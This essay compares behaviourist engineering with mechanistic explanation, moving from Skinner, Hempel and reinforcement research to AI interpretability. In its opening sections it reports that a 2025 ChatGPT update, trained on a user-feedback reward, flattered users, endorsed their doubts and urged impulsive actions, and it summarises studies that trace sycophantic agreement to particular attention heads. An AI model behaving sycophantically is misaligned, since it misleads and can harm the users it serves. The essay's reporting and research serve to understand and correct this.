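# Behavioural engineering and mechanistic explanation as research goals in psychology and AI

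## What do the two research goals ask for?

Behavioural engineering and mechanistic explanation are two goals that a researcher can pursue with anything that behaves, whether a rat, a person or a computer program. Behavioural engineering means shaping what a system does by arranging its inputs, rewards or training, and judging the work only by the resulting behaviour. A mechanistic explanation describes how organised parts inside the system, and their activities, produce the behaviour. Psychologists argued for much of the twentieth century over which goal their science should pursue. People who train and test artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice, with systems they can inspect completely but understand only in part.

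### A chatbot that flatters

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on a new number. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them little by little until the outputs improve. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a particular input, so they change with every sentence, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

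A language model is first trained on a large amount of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages. The company trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write its own responses, rates them using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. In April 2025 an update produced by this process made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Its early diagnosis was that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

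OpenAI also used a reward to fix the problem. For its next major model, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average score on a fixed set of test messages fell from 0.145 for the older model to 0.052 for the main version of the new one (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the figures do not isolate the reward's effect. They do show whether the flattery went down, which is what a behavioural engineer wants to know, and OpenAI could get them without examining the network's internals.

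Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked instead for the mechanism that leads models to agree with a user's wrong answer. They put multiple-choice science questions to three smaller, openly available models and kept the questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user had named a wrong answer. Then they copied activations from the successful runs into the failed ones to find where the user's opinion caused the error. In the model they studied most closely, the opinion reached the end of the prompt at around layer 12, but the model settled on an answer only from layer 17 onward. A small set of attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) brought the opinion to the end of the prompt. When the researchers disabled those heads, most of the false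 agreement disappeared, and accuracy on questions without a stated opinion barely changed. In the other two models, more heads were involved. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without proposing an answer, a different set of heads was responsible.

ChatGPT's faults included flattering users as well as agreeing with them when they were mistaken, and a mechanist would ask whether both behaviours have the same source. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate patterns of activation for excessive praise and false agreement, and could turn either up or down with little effect on the other. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy that read almost alike. A classifier using only the text sorted them with 57.8% accuracy, but the activations separated them perfectly from layer 14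 onward. An engineer whose score catches every mode may not need this distinction, but a mechanist who missed it would have the wrong explanation.

### Prediction, control and explanation

Predicting behaviour means stating in advance what a system will do. Controlling it means causing or preventing it by changing something one has access to. Explaining it means saying why it happens. It is possible to do some of these without the others, as a simple device can show, though people often speak as if the three always went together.

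The American psychologist B. F. Skinner's *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; B. F. Skinner Foundation edition, 2014) describes moving figures that ran on water in some seventeenth-century gardens. When a visitor stepped on a concealed platform, it opened a valve, water flowed into a piston, and a threatening figure swung out of the bushes.

A neighbour who watches from an upstairs window for a week learns that the figure leaps whenever somebody passes the rose bed. She can predict its leaps, but she can't get into the garden and doesn't know what makes it move. A gardener has discovered that closing a certain tap keeps the figure in the bushes all day. This gives him crude control, but he couldn't say when it would have leapt with the tap open. A plumber in another town has the drawings and can explain exactly how a footstep makes the figure leap. She can't predict whether it will leap this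 afternoon, because she doesn't know who will be walking there or whether the tank is full, and she is too far away to control it.

Control and prediction are not completely separate. The gardener predicts that closing the tap will stop the leaping, and any real control involves at least one such conditional prediction. Explanation can be separated from prediction more completely. Skinner's example was the old bell tower in Venice that collapsed into a heap of brick. A physicist may know how builders made the mortar and how the air wore it away, and so offer a plausible explanation, without having the particulars needed to account for the collapse with certainty.

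The two camps also use the word "explanation" differently. Skinner called the external conditions on which behaviour depends its causes, and he called the search for those dependencies a "causal or functional analysis". If the neighbour at the window could also run experiments, she would, in Skinner's sense, have made good progress towards explaining the figure, but a mechanist would say she only had a better description of what needs explaining.

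### From Watson to *Walden Two*

The American psychologist John B. Watson (1913) famously set out the aim of psychology as a whole in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*: "Its theoretical goal is the prediction and control of behavior." Watson, who worked with animals, opposed introspection, the practice of having trained observers report on their own sensations. He complained that psychologists blamed a colleague's failure to reproduce a result on untrained introspection, whereas physicists would suspect the apparatus.

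Watson wanted a psychology in which one could predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response. To study colour vision, for instance, an experimenter feeds an animal at one coloured light and punishes it at another until it reliably chooses the first. Watson asked whether the choice depends on the light's wavelength or only on its brightness, which control experiments can settle. He had no interest in whether the animal sees the colours as people do. His "final reason" for all such work was to learn methods for controlling behaviour. He did not deny that behaviour has internal mechanisms, and suggested that anatomists and physiologists could use the behaviourist's data to find the structures responsible.

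The same experiments could serve either goal. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied how animals come to respond to a signal that regularly precedes food, and he cared mainly about what this learning could reveal about the nervous system. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* contrasts him with Watson, who saw its practical uses.

Skinner took the aim over from Watson almost word for word. *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner*, an account of a 1979 symposium, quotes Skinner calling Watson's *Behaviorism* "the book which brought me into psychology". He was still quoting the opening of Watson's 1913 paper decades later, and in an extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Behavior of Organisms at Fifty* he praises its "carefully written sentences". In 1953 he wrote, "We undertake to predict and control the behavior of the individual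 organism." He treated behaviour as the effect and conditions outside the organism as the causes. Functional analysis, in his sense, means finding how behaviour varies with those conditions.

Behaviourism is a family of doctrines, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* sorts into types. Methodological behaviourism, Watson's main theme, holds that psychologists should study behaviour and leave mental states out of their science. Analytical behaviourism, found in the work of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is a thesis about meaning: to say that someone has a belief is to describe how that person tends to behave, without making any claim about an inner state. Critics reply that the description always needs another mental term. For example, someone who believes they have a dental appointment at two will tend to arrive at two only if they also want to be there, and "want"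 is a mental term. Radical behaviourism, the philosophy Skinner formulated in the 1940s, explains behaviour by environment and history, and includes private events such as thoughts and feelings among the things to be explained. The encyclopedia treats it as a form of psychological behaviourism that also has elements of the methodological and analytical types. Psychological behaviourism is the programme of explaining behaviour by stimuli, responses and learning histories.

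The term "behavioral engineering" goes back at least to 1948, when Skinner used it in *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community. A visitor asks how the community gets rid of jealousy. "It's simply a matter of behavioral engineering," replies a character named Frazier, who then describes the training. Children of three or four receive a lollipop dusted with powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show, and may eat it later if they have not licked it. They learn to put it out of sight. Later they stand hungry for five minutes in front of bowls of soup, and later still a coin toss decides which half of the group must wait another five minutes.

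Frazier wants to set up habits of self-control that lead to good conduct, rather than drill fixed responses, because nobody can foresee every situation the children will meet. He also insists that the community works out its schedules by experiment. The narrator suspects that Frazier never properly tested most of these practices, and asks how he can tell success from a lot of silently resentful children. Frazier answers that the community follows each child carefully.

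### Mechanisms and Marr's three levels

A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose activities together produce some phenomenon. In the garden, the parts are the platform, valve, piston and figure, and they must be connected in the right way to frighten anyone. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, ask for an account of this kind for AI systems. They point out that a relevant part of a neural network can be a single unit, a group of connected units or a pattern spread over many units. Programmers choose the number of layers, the number of units in each and the learning procedure, but a mechanist wants to describe the further structure that training builds on top of those choices.

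How detailed should the description be? Many cognitive scientists answer with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, which Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply to neural networks. Marr distinguished three levels:

- **Computational theory:** what the system computes, stated as a goal and a transformation from inputs to outputs.
- **Representation and algorithm:** how the system encodes its inputs and outputs, and by what procedure it gets from one to the other.
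- **Implementation:** the physical or software medium that carries out the procedure.

A shop till computes the sum of the prices. Its procedure might be column-by-column addition with carrying, in decimal or in binary, and its hardware might be brass wheels or a silicon chip. Two tills can give the same total for every bill and still differ in both procedure and hardware. For the sycophantic model, "gives the user's wrong answer in place of the right one" is a top-level description, because it covers only what goes in and what comes out. "Takes in the opinion first, then retrieves an answer under its influence" is a claim about procedure. Behavioural engineering aims to change the input-output relation, however the system realises it. Mechanists want to know the procedure and the parts that carry it out.

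### Two ways of being opaque

Kästner and Crook define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for one's purposes, meaning the robust patterns that underlie its behaviour. A system is therefore opaque to a particular person, at a particular time, for a particular purpose. Its workings may be hidden, or they may be visible but make no sense to that person.

A living brain is hard to observe. Skinner wrote in 1953 that direct information about the condition inside an organism was "seldom, if ever, available", and that nobody could directly alter neural processes at the right moment in an animal's life. Instruments have improved much since then, but no one can record every cell of a working human brain, let alone rerun the same moment with one connection cut.

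Researchers can do all of that with a neural network. Anyone who has the weights can save every activation, feed in the same sentence a thousand times, and change a single number to see what happens. Davies and Khakzar still call such networks "black boxes", because someone with a complete list of the numbers wouldn't know what any of them are for. Large models have millions of units, and one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. A description of the raw numbers at Marr's middle level is trivial: the network's representations are its lists of activations, and its algorithm is the whole calculation from input to output. That description fits every network, so it doesn't explain flattery in particular.

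A model can be opaque in both ways at once. If a company keeps a model's weights private, outside researchers have only its inputs and outputs to study, much as Watson did with his birds. The company's own staff have all the weights but must still work out what they mean.

### Why the choice has come back

Behaviourism dominated academic psychology in the 1950s. According to Davies and Khakzar, it then failed to explain how children acquire language and how people learn concepts, solve problems and hold things in working memory. In the cognitive revolution, psychologists turned to explanations based on mental representations and information processing, and cognitive science matured between roughly 1960 and 1985.

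Davies and Khakzar argue that most research on neural networks still rests on the behaviourist assumption that studying what models do is enough to understand their abilities and risks. They see mechanistic interpretability, which seeks the internal computations by which a network produces its outputs, as the start of a second cognitive revolution. They also regard the behavioural and mechanistic approaches as complementary. The comparison with behaviourism describes the field's practices better than its researchers' beliefs. A company can use a score to train a model not to flatter users without holding any behaviourist doctrine. Its staff may be sure that inner states exist and matter, but not need to refer to them for this task.

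The choice between engineering behaviour and explaining its mechanism returned with AI largely because of how developers make these systems. An engineer who designs a pump knows how it works before it runs. AI developers train a system to produce the behaviour and can adjust it with further rewards, but they never specify the procedure it follows. In this respect they are like psychologists studying rats, but they can also open the network and switch off its parts one at a time, which Skinner could not do with his animals. If people who have the weights don't study the inside of the network, they have therefore chosen to put their effort elsewhere.

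## Why did Skinner leave inner states out?

Skinner did not object in principle to explaining things by what goes on inside them. In *Science and Human Behavior*, he notes that every science has tried such explanations at some time, occasionally with success. His worry was that inner causes are hard to observe and therefore easy to make up. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance supposedly present in anything that could burn, and people credited the healing of wounds to a healing force.

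Skinner thought psychology still relied on many inner causes that explained nothing. If a professor turns up in the wrong classroom, people say he is absent-minded. If he forgets to set the reading, they say it slipped his mind, and if his lectures get duller every year, they say his mind is failing. Each time, they give the mind whatever property would account for the lapse, and the lapse is their only evidence for it. Explanations that appealed to the nervous system could also be empty. In the First World War, people attributed "shell shock" to nerve damage from explosions, although nobody had direct evidence of the damage. Other inner causes only restated the behaviour. "He has the smoking habit" describes the same facts as "he smokes a great deal", so it can't explain them.

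These are complaints about bad inner explanations, and Killeen (1984), in *Emergent behaviorism*, considered them Skinner's only valid ones. But Skinner also had an argument that would apply even to a good account of an inner state.

### From deprivation to drinking

Someone puts a glass of water in front of a person. Will the person drink? An experimenter can make it practically certain by withholding water for long enough beforehand. Heating the room, forcing heavy exercise or adding salt to an earlier meal also makes drinking more likely, and getting the person to drink a large quantity first brings the probability close to zero. A physiologist may point out that several of these operations make the body's fluids more concentrated, which somehow affects the nervous system. Somebody else may say that they make the person feel thirsty. Either way there is a chain of three links: an operation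 from outside, an inner condition and a piece of behaviour. Skinner's argument about the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. The environment, past and present, causes the inner state, and the inner state causes the behaviour.
2. Both links are lawful, so a law also connects the environment to the behaviour.
3. Direct information about the inner state is seldom available. Someone who infers thirst from the drinking hasn't explained the drinking, and someone who infers it from the hours without water still needs to know the hours.
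4. Nobody can change the inner state except by changing the environment.
5. The aim of the science is to predict and control behaviour.
6. The science can therefore relate behaviour directly to the environment and skip the middle link.

Skinner did not deny that inner states exist, but he called them "not relevant in a functional analysis". He argued that if a man stole a loaf because he was hungry, whatever made him hungry would be enough to explain the theft.

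Two of the premises describe the technology of 1953, and Skinner presented them that way. He conceded that independent information about the inner state would allow prediction without knowing the organism's history. He even called the inner state "a preferred type of variable", because it is a present condition, whereas the deprivation may lie in the past. He also said that a way to set the inner state directly would increase control, but that people would still control a great deal of behaviour through the environment, and those methods would still need analysis.

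He took a similar view of physiology. He expected neuroscientists to describe one day the exact neural conditions that immediately precede a response such as "No, thank you". Those conditions would have earlier neural causes, and the series would eventually lead back outside the organism. He also doubted that anyone would have the neural facts when they needed them. Late in life he gave brain science a larger part. *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* (Overskeid, 2018) quotes a 1989 passage in which he admits that any behavioural account has two gaps that only brain science can fill, one between stimulus and response and the other between a consequence and the change in behaviour it brings about. He was more critical of psychologists who inferred the brain's workings without observing them. "Cognitive science is premature neurology", he wrote in 1987, in a passage quoted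 in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It* (Moore, 2013).

### Toothache

Only one person can observe a toothache. Methodological behaviourists excluded it from science for that reason, but Skinner did not. Nobody else can respond to a man's inflamed tooth as he does, because nobody else has the same contact with it, but Skinner saw no reason to think that the stimulation from a tooth differs in nature from that of a hot stove. In a 1945 passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, Skinner insisted that the line between public and private is not the line between physical and mental. Radical behaviourists do without the mental altogether, so they can treat a private event as a physical event that is hard to access.

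Parents can teach a child the word "red" because they see the red things too. They cannot feel the child's toothache, so to teach "my tooth aches" they have to rely on public signs, such as the state of the tooth or a hand held to the jaw. Otherwise the child must extend words learned for public things to private ones, which would explain why the language of emotion is so metaphorical. Neither method is reliable, so Skinner concluded that reports of private events deserve some mistrust, and that people know themselves only as far as their community has been able to teach them.

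Skinner regarded much of thinking as behaviour too small for others to notice. A thought may come before an action, but he held that both result from the same outside variables. When a dinner bell makes a man think of dinner and salivate, for example, Skinner saw no evidence that the thought causes the salivation.

Skinner wasn't consistent about leaving inner states out. Overskeid points to a passage in which a person notices a faint haze at the edge of a forest. If he takes it for fog, he walks on, and if he takes it for smoke, he runs to give the alarm, so his interpretation seems to determine what he does. In 1984 Skinner allowed that private events "may be called causes, but not initiating causes". Overskeid complains, with some justice, that nobody has fully explained the difference between the two.

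### The theoretician's dilemma

In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel described a similar but more general puzzle, the theoretician's dilemma. Philosophers of his school separated observational terms, such as "position" and "colour", from theoretical ones, such as "force" and "electric charge". Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) sets the puzzle out in symbols. Let O be the observations a scientist already has, P some new observations and T a theory. Suppose O entails P only when combined with T. Then T entails the sentence "if O, then P", which mentions only observable things and lets the scientist infer P from O without T. The dilemma is that theoretical terms are dispensable either way, because a law about observables can replace them if they do their job, and nobody needs them if they don't.

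The logician William Craig had shown that the replacement is always possible for a suitably formalised theory, though the new version may need infinitely many axioms. If O is deprivation, P is drinking and T is thirst, the dilemma looks very similar to Skinner's argument. But Skinner's argument also has a premise about what an experimenter can manipulate, and that premise doesn't follow from logic alone.

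Hempel stated the dilemma in order to escape it. He replied that scientists reason inductively as well as deductively, drawing on evidence that makes a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, and that theoretical terms might be indispensable to inductive reasoning. Suppose a doctor's theory is that a certain infection causes a rash, a cough and, a week later, earache. The doctor can't deduce from a rash and a cough that earache will follow, because other things cause those symptoms too, but a doctor who sees both will suspect the infection and expect earache. Without the infection, the theory gives no reason to connect the symptoms. Someone could and might discover that earache tends to follow by recording many patients, but the doctor with the theory can expect it before anyone has kept the records.

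Philosophers later disputed whether induction needs theoretical terms. Hempel became dissatisfied with the standard picture of theories that his 1958 paper relied on. Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, quotes him calling that picture "misleading in several respects", though not strictly untenable.

### Resistance and electrons

The word "thirst" can mean two different things in this argument. Ten years before Hempel's paper, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) complained in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* that psychologists were mixing the two up. To state the resistance of a wire, they noted, is to say how much current a given voltage will produce, but an electron is supposed to be a thing, and statements about electrons go beyond the meter readings that support them.

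An intervening variable, like resistance, is a quantity one gets by grouping terms in a law about observables, and it is correct if and only if the law is. For example, the psychologist Clark Hull wrote an equation for "habit strength" in terms of four measurable quantities: the number of reinforcements, their size, their delay, and the timing of the stimulus relative to the response. MacCorquodale and Meehl worked out that one could regroup the same equation into 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables. Asking whether habit strength "really exists" is therefore just asking whether the equation fits the data.

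A hypothetical construct, like the electron, involves an entity or process that nobody has observed. If Hull also meant that reinforcement produces a certain change in the nervous system, he could be wrong even if his equation fitted every rat. Similarly, a physicist can derive the law that a gas's pressure times its volume is constant (at a fixed temperature) from tiny colliding particles, but can't derive the particles from the law. MacCorquodale and Meehl, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, called the additional content "surplus meaning". They thought psychoanalysts often added it without saying so. For example, psychoanalysts introduced "libido" as a general name for sexual needs but later described it as something that flows and gets dammed up, although the nervous system has no pipes for it to flow through.

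They judged Skinner to be almost free of hypothetical constructs, and concluded that "no finding about the inner events could prove disturbing to him". That makes his position very safe, but it also means that his inner variables explain nothing by themselves. If "thirst" is only a name for the joint effect of deprivation, salt and heat on drinking, an experimenter learns nothing from it that isn't already in the list of operations. A thirst that is a real state of the nervous system might turn out to have causes that aren't on the list, or effects on other behaviour, and only thirst in this sense can pose a problem for Skinner's argument.

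### Putting numbers on the chain

Some invented figures show how much trouble. Suppose that deprivation makes an animal thirsty with probability 0.9, and that without deprivation the probability is 0.1. A thirsty animal drinks with probability 0.8, and one that isn't thirsty with probability 0.05. Deprivation affects drinking only by way of thirst. The probabilities of drinking are then:

- after deprivation, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725
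- without deprivation, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

Withholding water raises the probability of drinking by 0.6. An experimenter who had never heard of thirst could discover this by counting and use it to control drinking, so Skinner is right that control does not require knowledge of inner states.

Knowing whether an animal is thirsty does improve prediction, however. Deprivation's effect on drinking is 0.6, the product of its effect on thirst (0.8) and thirst's effect on drinking (0.75), so the law linking deprivation to drinking is weaker than either of the laws it combines. If half the animals have gone without water, somebody who knows only which ones will correctly guess whether an animal drinks about 80% of the time, while somebody who knows which are thirsty will be right 87.5% of the time. The difference is greatest for the occasional animal that has gone without water and still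 isn't thirsty. Somebody who knows only its history would put its probability of drinking at 0.725, but the true figure is 0.05.

Now add a drug that always causes thirst, and another that always prevents it.

| Probability of drinking | Not deprived | Deprived |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.125 | 0.725 |
| Drug that causes thirst | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Drug that prevents thirst | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under either drug, deprivation has no effect on drinking, so the environmental law fails, but the law connecting thirst to drinking still holds. Skinner wrote that valid information about the inner state "can in no way alter" the relation between environment and behaviour. He was right about information, but intervening on the inner state can abolish that relation.

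A behaviourist can correctly answer that a drug comes from outside, as salt does, and belongs on the list of environmental variables. But each new drug would need its own trials before anyone knew what value to list for it. Someone who knows that a drug causes thirst, and how thirsty animals behave, can predict the value of 0.8 before giving the first dose.

### Screening off

Philosophers say that in this example thirst screens off deprivation from drinking. Once one knows whether the animal is thirsty, learning about its deprivation doesn't change the probability that it will drink. The reverse does not hold, because among deprived animals the thirsty ones are still far more likely to drink. This is an objection to skipping the middle link, as Skinner does, since that link is the most informative one. The objection isn't very damaging by itself. Deprivation is still a cause of drinking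 even though it comes earlier, and Skinner had already conceded that the inner state would be the better predictor if one could observe it.

The philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism is harder to answer, because it applies even when nobody can observe the inner state. Sober accepts that in a single chain from environment to thirst to behaviour, adding thirst makes no difference to what one should expect of the environment and the behaviour. But suppose that deprivation and salty food both lead to drinking only by causing thirst, and that a thirsty animal drinks with probability 0.8. Then no combination of the two can raise the probability of drinking above 0.8. An experimenter who has measured their effects separately, and doesn't suppose that they share an inner state, has no reason to expect that limit.

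Similarly, an inner state can make two kinds of behaviour correlated. Suppose thirst also makes an animal press a lever for water, with the same probabilities as for drinking, and each act depends only on thirst. Among deprived animals, those that drink will press the lever with probability 0.79, and those that don't drink with probability 0.54. If deprivation produced the two acts by separate routes, both probabilities would be 0.725. The hypothesis of a shared inner state therefore has consequences we can check without looking inside the animal. Sober's *Black box inference* proposes an empirical procedure for testing models with an intervening variable against models without one.

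*Snipping or Editing?* discusses how Sober would use such a test to check whether chimpanzees understand what a competitor can notice. The chimpanzee has chances to steal food quietly and to steal it out of sight. If one thought, roughly "the competitor will notice me", is behind both choices, they should be more strongly correlated than the circumstances alone would explain. If the chimpanzee has only learned two separate habits, they shouldn't be.

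Skinner would probably have looked for an explanation in the animals' histories. The deprived animals that neither drank nor pressed might have found a leaking tap the night before. That is a fair suspicion, and a correlation between two acts doesn't show what causes both. But the correlation does mean that a hypothesis about an inner state can be justified by predicting behaviour, which is the standard Skinner set.

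### The behaviourist reply

Moore quotes the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who compared behaviourists to people content to know that the Big Bang produced the present universe, with no interest in anything that happened in between. Hayes and Brownstein (1986), in *Mentalism, Behavior-Behavior Relations, and a Behavior-Analytic View of the Purposes of Science*, would say that this comparison mistakes the purpose of behaviour analysis, as researchers in Skinner's tradition call their field. Behaviour analysts want prediction and control together. The rule "thirsty animals drink" may help an experimenter predict behaviour, but it doesn't specify what to do to change it. Experimenters are always part of the animal's environment and can influence the animal only from there, so a rule that is complete for their purposes has to start with the environment.

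Even if good Monopoly players tended to be good at poker, few people would say that skill at Monopoly explains skill at poker, because both are clearly things the person does and both need explaining. Hayes and Brownstein think that "she plays well because she feels confident" has the same fault, and sounds better only because confidence seems to be a different kind of thing from behaviour. Critics had objected that astronomers explain the planets without controlling them. Hayes and Brownstein answered that this limit is technical, and that astronomers rely on physics that others have tested by controlled experiment.

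They don't claim that everyone must share their goals. Someone who explains a car by its pistons and spark plugs is satisfied with a description of the parts that correctly predicts new cases, and they don't object to a psychologist who wants the same, as long as the psychologist says so openly. This seems the right answer to Flanagan. It is less effective against a critic who also wants prediction and control, and who points out that knowing about thirst improves prediction and that a drug acting on thirst provides control.

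Hayes and Brownstein can accommodate the drug, and even the thirst. By "external" they mean outside the behaviour, not necessarily outside the skin, and they count any event as environmental if it could in principle allow both prediction and control. A thirst that one can set directly is therefore part of the environment. This definition saves the position but departs from Skinner, who placed the environment firmly outside the body. Overskeid doubts that the new boundary works either. If a man runs because he believes he is late, and believing is behaviour, as Hayes and Brownstein hold, then a cause of his running is not outside behaviour.

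### If someone can reach the middle link

Skinner's two technological premises fail for anyone who has a neural network's weights. They have plenty of direct information about its inner states, even if much of it is hard to interpret, and they can change those states directly, as Chen and colleagues did when they disabled attention heads. Such an intervention is equivalent to the thirst drug, and while it lasts, the law that previously connected prompts to answers may not hold.

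The other premises hold up better. A network's inner states still have outside causes, which are the training that set its weights and the text it is processing. As long as nobody interferes with the inside, a law still connects those causes to what the network does. Prediction and control was an aim, not a factual claim, so a new technique could not refute it. A developer may therefore still skip the middle link, but can no longer say, as Skinner could, that there is no other way to control the system. The developer has to argue that prompts and rewards already give enough prediction and control, and that studying the inside would not be worth the effort. For an outside researcher without the weights, Skinner's 1953 premises hold almost unchanged.

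## How well does reinforcement control behaviour when the mechanism is unknown?

Behaviourists trained animals and people for decades without knowing how a nervous system stores what it learns. Their results show that, in many cases, rewards can control behaviour well even when the mechanism is unknown.

### Shaping and schedules

Reinforcement, in Skinner's sense, is any consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. A trainer can only reinforce what an animal does, and a pigeon may never go near the spot on the wall that the trainer wants it to peck. Skinner's answer was shaping. In *Science and Human Behavior*, he describes feeding the bird first for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, then only for bringing its head near, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. Each stage makes the next behaviour likely enough to occur that the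 trainer can reinforce it.

Once the bird pecks reliably, the trainer doesn't have to reward every peck. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and Skinner recorded the effects of different rules for giving rewards. A fixed-ratio schedule delivers food after a set number of pecks, say 50. The bird pauses after each reward, then pecks quickly until the next. If the number varies unpredictably around an average, as on a slot machine, the bird pecks quickly with hardly any pauses. A fixed-interval schedule rewards the first peck after a set time, say five minutes, so the bird does little at first and speeds up as the time approaches. If the interval varies, the bird pecks at a steady, moderate rate. Birds rewarded only occasionally also keep pecking longer after the rewards stop than birds rewarded for every peck.

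The patterns appeared in very different animals. In 1956 Skinner printed records from a pigeon, a rat and a monkey side by side and wrote that it didn't matter which was which.

### The matching law

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons two keys to peck, each with its own variable-interval schedule, and found that they divided their pecks in roughly the same proportion as the rewards. If B1 and B2 are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R1 and R2 are the numbers of rewards the bird gets from them, then

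B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

Suppose the first key yields 40 rewards an hour and the second yields 20. The law predicts that two thirds of the pecks (40/60) will go to the first key. If the experimenter then cuts the first key to 10 rewards an hour, its predicted share falls to one third.

Animals often favour the richer key a little less than this. In 1974 William Baum proposed a more flexible version, B1/B2 = b(R1/R2)^a, where b is the bias towards one key and a is the sensitivity to the rewards. With no bias (b = 1) and a = 0.8, a fairly typical value, the first key's predicted share in the example falls from 67% to 64%.

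The law is compatible with more than one process. The bird might drift towards whichever key has recently given more food for the time spent on it, or it might choose at each moment the key more likely to have food waiting. Either process can produce something close to matching, and an experimenter using variable-interval schedules can predict the split without knowing which is right. On ratio schedules, however, the matching equation alone cannot predict which key the bird will favour. It implies that a bird using both keys gets the same number of rewards per peck from each. That is impossible if one key gives food after 10 pecks on average and the other after 20, so the equation can hold only if the bird puts all its pecks on one key, and it holds whichever key that is. Pigeons generally settle on the better key, as both proposed processes would predict.

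### Vouchers and therapy

Clinicians have used reinforcement to treat addiction. In contingency management, patients receive vouchers or prizes for evidence of a desired behaviour, such as a urine sample free of drugs. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (2021) reviewed 74 studies with 10,444 adults. Of these studies, 22 tested rewards for staying off stimulants, and 18 of those found a significant increase in abstinence. Treatment lasted 17 weeks on average, and the most a patient could earn averaged $14.51 a day.

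In the 18 stimulant studies with enough data to pool, the average outcome was 0.70 standard deviations better for treated patients than for controls (d = 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). If outcomes followed a bell curve, the average treated patient would do better than about 76% of the controls. That is a large benefit for a method that requires no theory of what stimulants do to the brain. However, the effect varied considerably between studies, and it was measured at the end of treatment, so it doesn't show how many patients relapsed once the vouchers stopped.

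*Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* summarises earlier meta-analyses that suggest some limits. One found that immediate rewards worked better than delayed ones, as an animal trainer would expect. Another found larger effects in shorter treatments, which may mean the benefit wears off.

The evidence for traditional behavioural treatment of autism is weaker than the evidence for vouchers. Applied behaviour analysis breaks skills into small steps and reinforces each one, often for many hours a week. *Parent Perceptions of the Effects of Early Intensive Behavioral Interventions* describes a meta-analysis of 11 controlled studies with 344 children. Children in the treatment groups received 12.5 to 38.5 hours a week for ten months to two years, and ended with higher IQ scores and better everyday skills than children in the control groups, who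 received a less intensive version. *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* reports on Project AIM, a 2020 meta-analysis of treatments for children under eight. Behavioural treatments had significant benefits when the reviewers included every kind of study. But when they kept only randomised trials, they found benefits only for developmental treatments and for a hybrid type that combines developmental and behavioural methods. Randomisation matters because families who seek out an intensive programme may differ from families who don't, and only randomisation removes that difference.

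### Raccoons, sick rats and an unrewarded maze

Keller and Marian Breland, two former students of Skinner, left academia to train animals for shows and advertisements. They trained thousands of animals from dozens of species, mostly successfully. Their 1961 article "The Misbehavior of Organisms" describes the exceptions. They trained a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box. It managed this with one coin, though it was reluctant to let go. When it had two coins, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time, dipped them into the box and pulled them out again. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank began to drop them on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. This behaviour delayed the food, so it should have died out, but it got worse over the weeks, and making the animals hungrier didn't help.

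Raccoons rub and rinse their food, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards whatever the species instinctively does with food. Skinner replied that natural selection also shapes behaviour through its consequences, and that no inner explanation is needed when inherited behaviour intrudes on learned behaviour. Later behaviourists explained more specifically that a coin that regularly precedes food becomes a signal for food, as in Pavlov's experiments, and the animal starts to treat the coin as if it were food.

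Both replies are reasonable, but neither would have helped the Brelands unless they already knew how raccoons eat. They couldn't have learned that from the animal's record of rewards, but they didn't need to dissect a raccoon either. A naturalist who had watched one by a stream could have warned them.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling found a similar dependence on the animal in 1966. They let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a flash and a click with each lick. Some of the rats then received electric shocks, and others became ill from radiation or a drug. The rats that had been ill later avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. All the rats had met the same signals, so how easily they learned depended on which signal was paired with which consequence. Garcia's group also showed that rats could connect a taste with illness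 that began more than an hour later, although most psychologists thought that a consequence had to follow within seconds. In 1979 the psychologist Alexandra Logue replied that taste aversion obeys the usual laws of learning, but with unusual values for the delay and the number of trials. Her account preserves the laws, but a trainer still has to find out the values for each combination of signal and consequence.

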